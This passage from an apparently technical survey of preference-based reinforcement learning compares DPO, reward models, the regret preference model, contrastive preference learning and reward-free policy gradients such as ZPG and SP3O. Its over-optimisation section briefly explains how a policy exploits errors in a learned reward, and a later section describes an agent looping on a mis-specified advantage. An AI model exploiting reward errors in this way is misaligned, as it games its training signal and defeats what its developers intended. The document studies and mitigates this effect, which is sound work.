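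Online DPO, which collects new judgements on the model's own answers during training, doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues prove that a performance gap can remain even with a sampling scheme designed to bring DPO's training close to the true objective. But if the reward model and the language model have the same limits, online DPO can outperform both standard DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model.

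The researchers tested these predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), comparing two-stage training with online DPO over three runs each. Another trained model supplied the true reward. They weakened the language model by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last part. Two-stage training did better when the reward model was perfect and the language model was weakened, while online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether or not the language model was also weakened. The results fit the theory, though the experiment was small and the researchers imposed the models' limits deliberately.

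### Why a policy is harder to learn

In practice, nobody freezes half of a language model, so the theory matters most if either the reward model or the policy is naturally harder to learn. Swamy et al. and Shi et al. both argue that the policy is harder to learn.

A reward model scores a finished answer. A policy has to choose the first token before the rest exists, so it must take into account how the answer is likely to continue. Suppose that after a certain first token, the reference policy finishes with an answer worth 1 half the time and with one worth 0 otherwise. With $\beta = 1$, DPO has to learn a value for that token of

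$$\log\big(0.5\,e^{1} + 0.5\,e^{0}\big) = 0.62.$$

If the reference policy reached the good ending nine times out of ten, the value would be 0.93. DPO would then have to learn a different quantity even though the reward is the same, because the quantity depends on both the judge's preferences and the reference policy's behavior.

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate how a reward model's task can be simpler than a policy's. The reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without passing through a wall, while the policy has to choose the correct turn in every cell.

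Shi and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem about limited data. In their task, each answer has two tokens, and the reward for the first token depends on $k$ out of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, the squared error in the learned reward differences is of order $(k \log d)/n$ for a reward model that exploits the sparsity, but at least of order $d/n$ for DPO. They cite a study in which 4 to 8% of the features were enough for an effective reward model. With 50 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's squared error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

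The theorem doesn't show that a practical reward model beats DPO, because the reward model achieves that rate only with an estimator that is impractical to compute for many features. For an efficient estimator, the guarantee is of order $\sqrt{(k \log d)/n}$. The lower bound for DPO requires $n$ to be at least of order $d^2$, or about a million comparisons here. With that many comparisons, the efficient estimator's guarantee is roughly 0.02 and DPO's error is about 0.001, though the estimator may do better than its guarantee. In experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons and the same starting model, however, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer.

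### Testing the explanations

Swamy and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison of the two routes. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. They used the DPO loss for both routes to rule out a difference between PPO and DPO as optimisers.

The offline version trained on the human comparisons. The other version used a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, starting from the same model. It sampled 25 summaries per post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst as a new pair. This method is also called online DPO, but unlike the version of Shi and colleagues, it uses no new judgements. It is two-stage training with the DPO loss in place of PPO.

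Online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and this gap stayed roughly the same with fewer human comparisons. A round of online training also improved a model that had already gone through offline DPO, without any additional human data.

They then tested several explanations:

- Fresh samples might make the search for a good policy easier. If so, more of them should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate.
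- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But the advantage persisted when all the comparisons came from a single model.
- Offline DPO might fail to keep the policy close to the reference. Earlier work by Yuda Song's group had proved that offline methods need data with better coverage for this reason. Swamy and colleagues accept it as a contributing factor, but they used the same form of regularisation in both versions and still found a gap.
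- Reward models might generalise better to new answers. They did, but they were also more accurate on new comparisons of the familiar kind, which leaves open why they learn better in the first place.

The remaining explanation is the one from the maze example. If the reward is simpler than the best policy, and neural networks learn simple functions from less data, then fitting a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the language model was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as a reward model the same size as the language model.

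If this explanation is correct, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging an answer is no easier than producing one. For two-word summaries, the two tasks are about equally easy, and online training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. The researchers then replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures overlap with a human-written summary. Predicting that score requires information about the human summary, and a model with that information could simply write the summary. Online training brought no gain in this experiment.

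The ROUGE-L result is the more convincing of the two, because further offline training still raised the score slightly, so there was room for improvement, whereas two-word summaries may differ little in quality. All these experiments concern summaries, and Swamy and colleagues present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it. They expect a larger gap on tasks that require long-range planning, where judging a result is much easier than producing it.

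### Over-optimisation

The argument for reward models depends on their being accurate on the answers the policy will give. A policy trained too far against a learned reward exploits the reward's errors, which researchers call over-optimisation.

If the reward model overrates an answer by 2, the formula for the best policy multiplies that answer's weight by an extra factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$ and about 485 million when $\beta = 0.1$. A rare answer with a badly inflated score can therefore dominate the policy's output. A higher $\beta$ limits this effect but also limits how much the policy can improve.

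Ouyang and colleagues used the KL penalty for this purpose. They also collected some comparisons of answers from models already trained with PPO. Christiano and colleagues had found it essential in their simulated tasks to keep collecting comparisons as the policy trained. For InstructGPT, however, most of the comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations, so Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on the penalty. Kaufmann and colleagues describe another approach, which maximises the reward only up to a threshold.

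Over-optimisation remains a problem in DPO, which has no separate reward model but learns its implicit reward from the same limited data. Rafailov and colleagues saw a slight decline in performance late in one training run and did not settle whether over-optimisation was the cause.

DPO's loss has two weaknesses. First, it depends only on the margin between two answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, log-ratios of −1 and −4 give the same margin of 0.3 as +2 and −1, although in the first case both answers have become less probable than under the reference model. The lost probability must go to other answers, which may include bad ones that nobody compared. Second, a typical data set contains each pair only once. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the margin grows, so if the model is flexible enough, training keeps pushing the margin up without limit, whatever the value of $\beta$.

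A reward model can also exaggerate the gap between two answers that a judge compared once. But the second stage applies the KL penalty to the answers that the policy produces, and developers can raise $\beta$ without refitting the reward model.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by running code against a set of tests. The result serves as the reward, so training doesn't require preferences. Swamy and colleagues note that two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, learned by reinforcement learning on their own answers. The researchers expect their argument about simple rewards to apply equally to reward models trained on labels of "correct" and "incorrect".

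Such checks cover only some of what people ask for. About 57% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used in 2022 were requests for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or answers to questions, which are easier to score automatically. No test suite can determine which of two short stories is better, so a reward for writing stories has to come from someone's judgement or from a model of it.

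## Comparing decisions instead of rewards: the regret model and contrastive preference learning

A judge who compares two complete answers to a prompt can see how both end, but a clip of a robot usually stops before the outcome. The judge can add up the rewards in the clip, as the partial return model assumes, or consider whether the robot was doing the right thing. These two ways of judging often lead to different choices, and an algorithm has to assume one of them.

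### Two ways to judge a clip

Suppose a robot is 10 steps from its goal and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial return model predicts that the judge will choose each clip 50% of the time. Most people would choose the clip in which the robot gets closer.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by how far the decisions in them fall short of optimal ones. Write $V^*(s)$ for the return that the best policy expects from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ first and following the best policy afterwards. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one.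 The regret of a segment $\sigma$ adds up these shortfalls,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

and the regret model puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)\big)}.$$

This quantity describes a single clip and has nothing to do with learning regret.

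From the starting point, the best policy incurs a total penalty of 10. The robot that took two steps towards the goal has incurred 2 and would incur 8 more under the best policy, for a total of 10, so its regret is 0. The other robot has also incurred 2 but would incur 12 more, for a total of 14, so its regret is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that the judge will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

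When nothing happens by chance, the regret of a segment that runs from $s_0$ to $s_k$ simplifies to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big].$$

The regret model still counts the reward in the clip, but it also counts the change in the robot's expected future reward. If two segments start in the same state and both run to the end of the episode, the value terms cancel and the regret and partial return models agree. They differ most for short clips from the middle of a task, which robotics usually uses. In another example from the 2022 paper, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while a second car escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial return model favours the first car because it has collected more reward so far.

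Despite their instructions, the human judges in Christiano and colleagues' Enduro experiment seem to have judged similarly when they rewarded progress towards overtaking a car.

### Judging the decision or the luck

Chance can make a good decision turn out badly or a poor one turn out well. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win gives a high partial return, but it was still a poor decision, so the regret model predicts that the judge will rate it low. A judge could take a middle position and count both the winnings and the improved prospects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate model, based on the change in expected return. This model uses the simplified formula above even when chance affects the outcome, and it is identical to the regret model when chance plays no part.

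Judging decisions makes some goals easier to identify. In the earlier example of two drugs, a doctor who compared outcomes without error revealed how the outcomes ranked, but not whether the riskier drug was worth taking. A doctor who follows the regret model would prefer the riskier drug whenever it is the better choice, even for a patient it failed to help.

Knox and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2022 paper. Given unlimited comparisons of all possible segments, the regret model always identifies the set of optimal policies, whether or not the judge makes random errors. The partial return model can fail to do so in three situations:

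- The judge never errs, as in the example of the two drugs.
- Episodes can vary in length, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined can change the best policy. If the cost of 1 per step became a gain of 1, the robot would avoid the goal forever.
- Segments are one step long. The discount factor then has no effect on the comparisons, although it can change which policy is best.

However, this result depends on the regret model's assumption that the judge has already worked out which action is better. The judge's answers also depend only on the actions' long-run values, so they may not show what to do if the transition probabilities change, as Skalse and colleagues found. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of preference. One kind would show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and the other that buying a ticket is a mistake.

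### The delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game in which a van drives across a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, a coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. After driving the van, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. The researchers removed people who misunderstood the game, including anyone who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

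They then measured how well each model predicted preferences that it hadn't been fitted to:

| Model | Average loss | Equivalent probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits people's answers better than the partial return model, but both leave most of the variation unexplained. Stronger evidence for the regret model is that, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more. The partial return model can't explain this.

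The researchers also learned reward functions from the preferences and tested the resulting policies. With about 180 preferences or more, both the regret and partial return models always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 20 to 90, the regret model did so more often. These results included a second batch of pairs that the researchers had collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the partial return model's policies did worse than driving at random.

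The study has two limitations. The participants knew the exact value of everything in the game, whereas people judging a backflip or a conversation don't have that information. The van's moves also had no random effects, so the results can't show whether people judged the decisions themselves or the change in the van's prospects.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that methods built on partial return have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. Both models have the form

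$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_{\sigma_1} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} g(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where $g$ is the reward under the partial return model and the optimal advantage under the regret model. An algorithm that fits $g$ to the comparisons does the same calculation either way. If people judge by regret, what a developer calls a reward model is really an estimate of the optimal advantage.

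In the example with the goal, the true reward is −1 for every step. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, because a step away makes the route two steps longer. If the agent treats these advantages as rewards, it will still go to the goal. In general, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the best possible total from any state is also 0. The agent achieves this total by always taking the action with the highest immediate reward. The optimal policies therefore stay the same, and the discount factor no longer matters.

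Mistaking the advantage for a reward can even speed up learning. It is a form of potential shaping in which each state's potential is its optimal value, so the agent finds out immediately whether a step was good. In simulations, a standard algorithm learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward.

The trouble comes from errors in the estimate. Adding a constant to $g$ doesn't change comparisons between segments of equal length, so the algorithm can learn values that are all too high or too low. If they are 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal is worth 1.5 and a step away is worth −0.5. Going forward and back then earns 1 each time, so an agent that doesn't discount the future will shuttle between two cells forever instead of finishing. If the values are too low, the agent may end the episode early in a task where it ought to continue.

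Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on small grid worlds, with simulated preferences that followed the regret model. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest value of $g$. Adding a constant doesn't affect the second kind of agent, since it raises the value of every action equally. The two kinds performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, which kind did better depended, as predicted, on whether the agent could earn a positive total by going around a loop.

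Artificially extending each episode with zero-reward steps after it ends, and including those steps in the comparisons, partly fixes the problem. This brought the best value in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. The 2023 paper suggests that the same problem may be one reason researchers often make all episodes the same length, as Christiano and colleagues did.

The paper also reinterprets chatbot training. InstructGPT's training treats each reply as a separate task, ignoring the rest of the conversation. But if people choose the reply that is better for the whole conversation, the learned score is an advantage, and picking the highest-scoring reply is correct for that conversation. The code is the same under either interpretation. The new interpretation is right only if the judges actually thought ahead, and the paper's experiments don't include conversations.

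### Teaching people to judge as the algorithm assumes

A developer could ask people to judge in the way the algorithm assumes, instead of changing the algorithm to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. They showed some participants the partial return or the regret of every path, trained others to calculate one of these quantities, and only reworded the question for others. Control groups compared the same kinds of paths without any of these interventions.

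| Change | People per group | Answers moved towards partial return | Answers moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| showing the number for each path | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| training in the same game | 10 | yes | yes |
| training, then judging a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| rewording the question | 9 | yes, slightly | no significant change |

Displaying the numbers isn't possible in practice, because it requires the reward function that the developer is trying to learn. Training is possible, but calculating regret is hard. Participants who learned to do it in the delivery game and then moved to a spaceship game reported more difficulty concentrating than those who had learned partial return. Even so, the untrained control group's answers fitted the regret model better than the partial-return group's answers fitted the model they had just learned. This supports the 2022 finding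 in a second game.

The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with two reworded questions, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?". In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, they asked a third question, meant to make people judge by the change in expected return. It instead moved their answers significantly towards regret, which suggests that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict.

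Preferences that fit the assumed model better didn't always produce a better reward function. Participants trained in partial return followed that model more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward under the partial return model.

### Contrastive preference learning

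If comparisons contain information about the optimal advantage, an algorithm could learn that function and choose the best action in each state. But a function fitted to the comparisons may not be the optimal advantage for any reward. The older solution, used in the 2022 study, was to learn a reward and recalculate the regret whenever the reward changed. This required approximations researchers had tried only in small grid worlds.

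Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way to learn the policy directly. Their method, CPL, starts from a common variant of reinforcement learning that pays the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. In each state, the best policy maximises the average of $Q^*(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s)$, where $Q^*$ now includes future bonuses. The solution has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, but without a reference policy:

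$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

The value of the state, including the bonuses, is $V^*(s) = \alpha \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q^*(s,a')/\alpha}$. Substituting it gives $\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha}$, and therefore

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The optimal advantage of an action is its log-probability under the best policy, multiplied by a constant. CPL puts this into the regret model, which then contains no rewards or values, and replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$. Give each segment the score

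$$S_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

and write $\sigma^+$ for the segment the judge preferred and $\sigma^-$ for the other. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \text{logistic}\big(S_\theta(\sigma^+) - S_\theta(\sigma^-)\big)\Big].$$

For example, suppose both segments have two steps and $\alpha = \gamma = 1$. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the other segment 0.2 and 0.5, the products are 0.4 and 0.1. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is then $0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8$. Training uses ordinary supervised learning to raise the probability of the actions in preferred segments relative to those in rejected ones.

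CPL uses neither a reward signal nor a reward model, but it still assumes a hidden reward, because the optimal advantage that the judge relies on is defined by a reward. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the regret model. CPL also removes the undetermined constant that can trap an agent in a loop, because adding a constant to every log-probability would make the probabilities no longer sum to 1.

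DPO is a special case of CPL. If each segment is a single action, both segments start in the same state, and a KL penalty replaces the bonus for randomness, the state's value cancels and CPL's loss becomes DPO's. CPL also works on tasks with many steps, including those in which actions have random effects, which DPO can't handle. The regret model excludes luck from the comparison, so CPL needs only the probabilities of the agent's own actions.

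### Actions that nobody compared

With limited data, many policies can have the same loss. Suppose a state has three actions, and the judge has compared only the first two, preferring each half the time. A policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fits these preferences perfectly. So does one with 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which mostly takes the action the judge has not compared. DPO has a similar weakness.

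To fix this, CPL multiplies the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so the loss uses $S_\theta(\sigma^+) - \lambda S_\theta(\sigma^-)$. The scores are sums of log-probabilities, which are negative when the actions are discrete, so the loss now rises when the policy gives both segments low probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, the first policy in the example has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43, up from 0.69 for both. The policy therefore stays closer to behaviour that appears in the data, good or bad. Hejna and colleagues often also trained the policy to imitate the recorded segments first, which helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

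### Robot-arm experiments

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. A program labelled the segments using regret estimates from a fully trained agent. The main alternative, P-IQL, fitted a reward model under the partial return assumption, then used it to train a policy from the same recordings.

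When the policies received the positions of the arm and the objects as numbers, CPL did better than the earlier methods on five of the six tasks with 10,000 comparisons. With camera images and the same number of comparisons, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally. CPL had a clearer advantage when the program ranked every segment in a smaller set of 2,500, which gives about 3 million pairs. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL, because CPL learned only a policy.

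These labels follow the regret model exactly, so the experiments show how CPL performs when its assumption holds. The labels don't match P-IQL's reward-based preference model, but this is less unfair to P-IQL than it seems, because using an accurate estimate of the advantage function as the reward still leads to the right policy.

A smaller experiment used real people's preferences about two simulated walking robots. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. Preference Transformer is another method that trains a reward model.

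| Robot and number of human preferences | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was far ahead in one case and far behind in another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that it did poorly on Walker because a single person labelled that data using rules planned in advance, so the labels may not reflect regret. With so few preferences, they also had to train a separate model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, and they used it to label many more pairs. That model doesn't assign rewards to steps, but it makes CPL less simple.

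### Judges who don't know the best behaviour

The regret model requires the judge to recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that this requirement is less realistic where people lack expertise, and they made the delivery game hard enough that participants often couldn't work out the best route. The regret model still predicted their answers better than partial return did, so it can be useful even when judges are moderately ignorant of the optimal behaviour.

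Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem than occasional ones. A beginner who watches ten moves from a chess game may reject a good sacrifice because it looks like a blunder. CPL would then make the sacrifice less likely, and more answers from the same beginner wouldn't correct the mistake. A judge who sees the whole game only needs to know who won. When two complete episodes start in the same state and involve no chance, they differ in regret by as much as they differ in return, so judging longer segments takes less expertise. But CPL's memory use grows with segment length, and long segments make credit assignment harder.

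In 2024, Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed the bootstrapped return model, in which the judge adds the reward in the clip to an estimate of the reward that will follow. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, it is close to the change-in-expected-return model but doesn't assume that the estimate comes from an optimal policy or that the judge knows how the environment works.

CPL also requires knowing how strongly the judge discounts the future. Hejna and colleagues list this as a limitation because people would find their discount rate difficult to communicate.

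### Vision-language models as judges, and other recent uses

The preferences can come from a model instead of a person. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained CPL on preferences from Gemini, a Google model that can interpret images. For each comparison, Gemini received three frames from each of two segments and a short description of the task, such as "to open the drawer". It described and compared the segments, then gave a verdict. Ten thousand comparisons took about ten hours.

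Between 20% and 30% of Gemini's labels were wrong. The average success rates on four simulated robot-arm tasks were:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| imitating the recordings | 52% |
| reward model trained on Gemini's preferences | 62% |
| CPL trained on Gemini's preferences | 70% |
| CPL trained on correct preferences | 78% |

Gemini's preferences thus provided about two thirds of the improvement over imitation that correct ones did. The effect of the errors varied widely by task. In sliding a plate, where about 81% of the labels were correct, Gemini's preferences worked as well as correct ones. In sweeping a puck into a hole, where 69% were correct, success fell from 84% with correct preferences to about 66% with Gemini's. Luu and colleagues reduced the effect of errors by discarding ties and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. They chose how much of the network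 to switch off separately for each task and reported the best result, so the 70% is somewhat optimistic. On a real robot arm, their method also had the highest success rates in picking up a banana and opening a drawer, with ten attempts per method on each task.

In *RoDiF*, Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026) adapt the idea to diffusion policies, which produce a robot's action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They treat these steps as part of the decision process, so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its steps. They then apply an advantage-based preference model, and report that their method still performs well when 30% of the labels are wrong. To use comparisons of whole trajectories, they assume that each action in the preferred trajectory is probably better than the action at the same point in the other one. This is a stronger assumption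 than CPL makes, because a robot can lose a comparison through one bad mistake even if its other actions were good.

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* uses CPL as one way to learn a set of skills from the preferences of people who want different things but all avoid the same dangers. A second policy then combines the skills to do a new task. This policy still needs a reward for the task, which the designer writes without including safety. Training on that reward alone led to severe safety violations, while combining the skills greatly reduced them.

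## Policy gradients without a reward model: from policy racing to SP3O

DPO and CPL train a policy without a reward model, but both depend on a formula that connects the best policy to the hidden reward. DPO's formula fails when actions have random effects, and CPL needs judges who can recognise optimal decisions. A third approach uses comparisons to estimate how much better one policy is than another and then moves towards the better one, which requires no such formula.

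A policy is usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$. The policy gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction of parameter change that raises the expected return fastest, and algorithms such as PPO estimate it from rewards. *SP3O*, which Evan Assmus, Qining Zhang and Lei Ying published in August 2026, estimates it from votes on short segments. The first methods of this kind used no gradient and searched for better policies by trial and error.

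### Ranking, guessing and racing policies

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) had a robot demonstrate one policy at a time while an expert ranked it against the earlier ones. The algorithm learned from these rankings how to score policies. An evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a policy and keeps the improvements, then used the scores to pick the next policy to demonstrate. In a simulated maze, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 for a search that asked the expert about every candidate.

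The score was a weighted sum of the time the robot spent in each of its sensor states. This is close to a reward model, since the weights act as rewards for being in those states. Akrour and colleagues also tried scoring policies by the parameters of their neural networks, but this was no faster than asking the expert every time.

A year later, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, assumed a hidden target policy instead of a hidden reward. Their expert watched two short runs from the same state, often only 10 steps long, and chose the one that looked more like the target. The learner kept a probability distribution over possible targets. In the mountain car problem, 50 queries chosen to change this distribution as much as possible worked as well as more than 500 random ones. In two of the other three tasks, choosing queries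 carefully made little difference. A program that knew the target answered all the queries and measured similarity the same way the learner did, which made the task easier than it would be with a person.

Evolutionary search can work without scores because it only requires identifying the best candidates. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning: Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) did this by racing the candidates. Every candidate policy produces roll-outs, which the algorithm compares in pairs. It stops testing a candidate once the results show with high confidence whether that candidate belongs among the best few. An incomparable pair counts as half a win for each side. Because the results can be circular, the algorithm ranks candidates by how many others they beat.

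This method needs no reward signal, reward model or hidden reward. Its main drawback is that similar policies take many roll-outs to tell apart. The number grows with the inverse square of the winning margin, so a policy that wins 55% of the time takes about 16 times as many as one that wins 70%. Busa-Fekete and colleagues allowed at most 100 roll-outs per policy in a race, but the algorithm compares every roll-out of one policy with every roll-out of the other, so a single pair of policies can still require 10,000 comparisons. A person can't easily make that many, though a programmed rule can.

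### Nudging the policy: ZPG

A race shows which policy is better but not by how much. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, used the size of the difference to estimate the policy gradient. "Zeroth-order" means that the method compares the values of two policies and never computes a derivative of the return. Each update of their algorithm, ZPG, works as follows:

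1. Choose a random direction $v$ in the space of parameters, and shift the policy a small distance $c$ in that direction.
2. Run the original and the shifted policy to produce $N$ pairs of trajectories.
3. Ask $M$ judges to vote on each pair.
4. Turn each vote share into a difference in return by running the link function backwards. If 60% prefer the shifted policy's trajectory, the logistic link gives a difference of 0.41.
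5. Average the differences, and move the parameters along $v$ if the average is positive or the opposite way if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the average.

With $d$ parameters and a vote share of $p_n$ for pair $n$, the estimated gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{d}{c}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \Phi^{-1}(p_n)\right) v.$$

The factor $d$ is there because one random direction captures only a small part of the gradient. The algorithm caps the vote shares because a unanimous vote would otherwise imply an infinite difference. The shift $c$ can't be too small, because dividing by it magnifies the errors in the vote shares.

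ZPG uses no reward signal and no reward model, but it assumes a hidden return and a known link function. Actions may have random effects, and the return may be any function of the whole trajectory. Zhang and Ying prove that ZPG approaches a stationary policy, one that no small change noticeably improves. Their guarantee requires on the order of $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$ votes, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $d$ is the number of policy parameters, $H$ is the episode length, and $\epsilon$ measures how far from stationary the policy may be. Doubling $d$ therefore multiplies the bound by 256. This is a worst-case bound, but it offers little reassurance about a network with thousands of parameters.

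The ZPG experiment used a 5-by-5 grid where, at each step, there was a 0.4 probability that the agent moved in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Every method used 1,000 pairs of trajectories per update and 1,000 simulated judges per pair, or a million votes per update. The table shows the average return of the final policies.

| Method | Logistic judges | Judges with a different link |
|---|---|---|
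| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 |
| reward model and PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 |

DPO did very badly, partly because its derivation doesn't allow for random effects and partly because it had to stay close to a poor reference policy. With logistic judges, ZPG's lead over PPO was small, and their ±0.09 confidence intervals overlapped. The lead was larger with the other judges, but in those cases ZPG had the correct link function while its competitors assumed a logistic one. Cutting the panel to 100 judges per pair lowered ZPG's return only slightly, to 2.02.

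ZPG tests only one direction per update. Assmus and colleagues say such methods generally converge more slowly than those that compute a gradient, especially with large networks.

### A gradient from pairs: P3O

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, showed how to compute a policy gradient from differences in reward. For a language model that gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, the ordinary policy gradient is the average of $r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$. Subtracting the policy's average reward from $r(y)$ leaves this gradient unchanged. That average is also the expected reward of a second answer $y'$ sampled from the same policy, so

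$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\Big].$$

For each pair of answers, P3O makes $y$ more probable if it is better than $y'$ and less probable if it is worse. Only the difference in reward matters, so rewards of 3 and 1 have the same effect as rewards of 13 and 11. PPO, by contrast, can learn different policies from two reward models that agree on every comparison if one gives higher scores to all answers to some prompt. P3O also doesn't need a critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict the average reward.

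The original P3O gets the differences from a trained reward model, but Assmus and colleagues get them from votes when they use P3O in their experiments. SP3O removes two restrictions of P3O, which treats a whole answer as a single action and requires both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt.

### How SP3O works

SP3O stands for Segment Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization. It trains a policy in rounds:

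1. Copy the current policy as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and run it to produce a batch of trajectories.
2. Cut each trajectory into segments of $L$ steps and draw pairs of segments at random. Segments from later in a trajectory are less likely to come up. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L = 20$, the second segment has 0.82 times the weight of the first, and the third 0.67 times.
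3. Have $M$ judges vote on each pair, and turn the vote share into a difference in return.
4. Take several gradient steps using these differences, and start the next round with the new policy.

The two segments in a pair can begin in different states. The judges compare them by the reward collected before the last step plus an estimate of what the last action leads to:

$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1}\, r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\,\hat Q(s_L,a_L).$$

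$\hat Q$ is the judge's estimate of the return from taking the last action and then following the reference policy. It may be wrong by up to $\nu$. The judge prefers one segment to another with a probability given by the logistic function of the difference in $G$.

Under the regret model, judges measure each decision against the best possible behaviour, but here they only have to predict how the policy they are watching will continue. If that policy usually falls over soon after it starts to run, they should mark down a clip of it running, even if a better policy could stay upright from there. Assmus and colleagues argue that people can learn how the policy tends to continue from the clips themselves.

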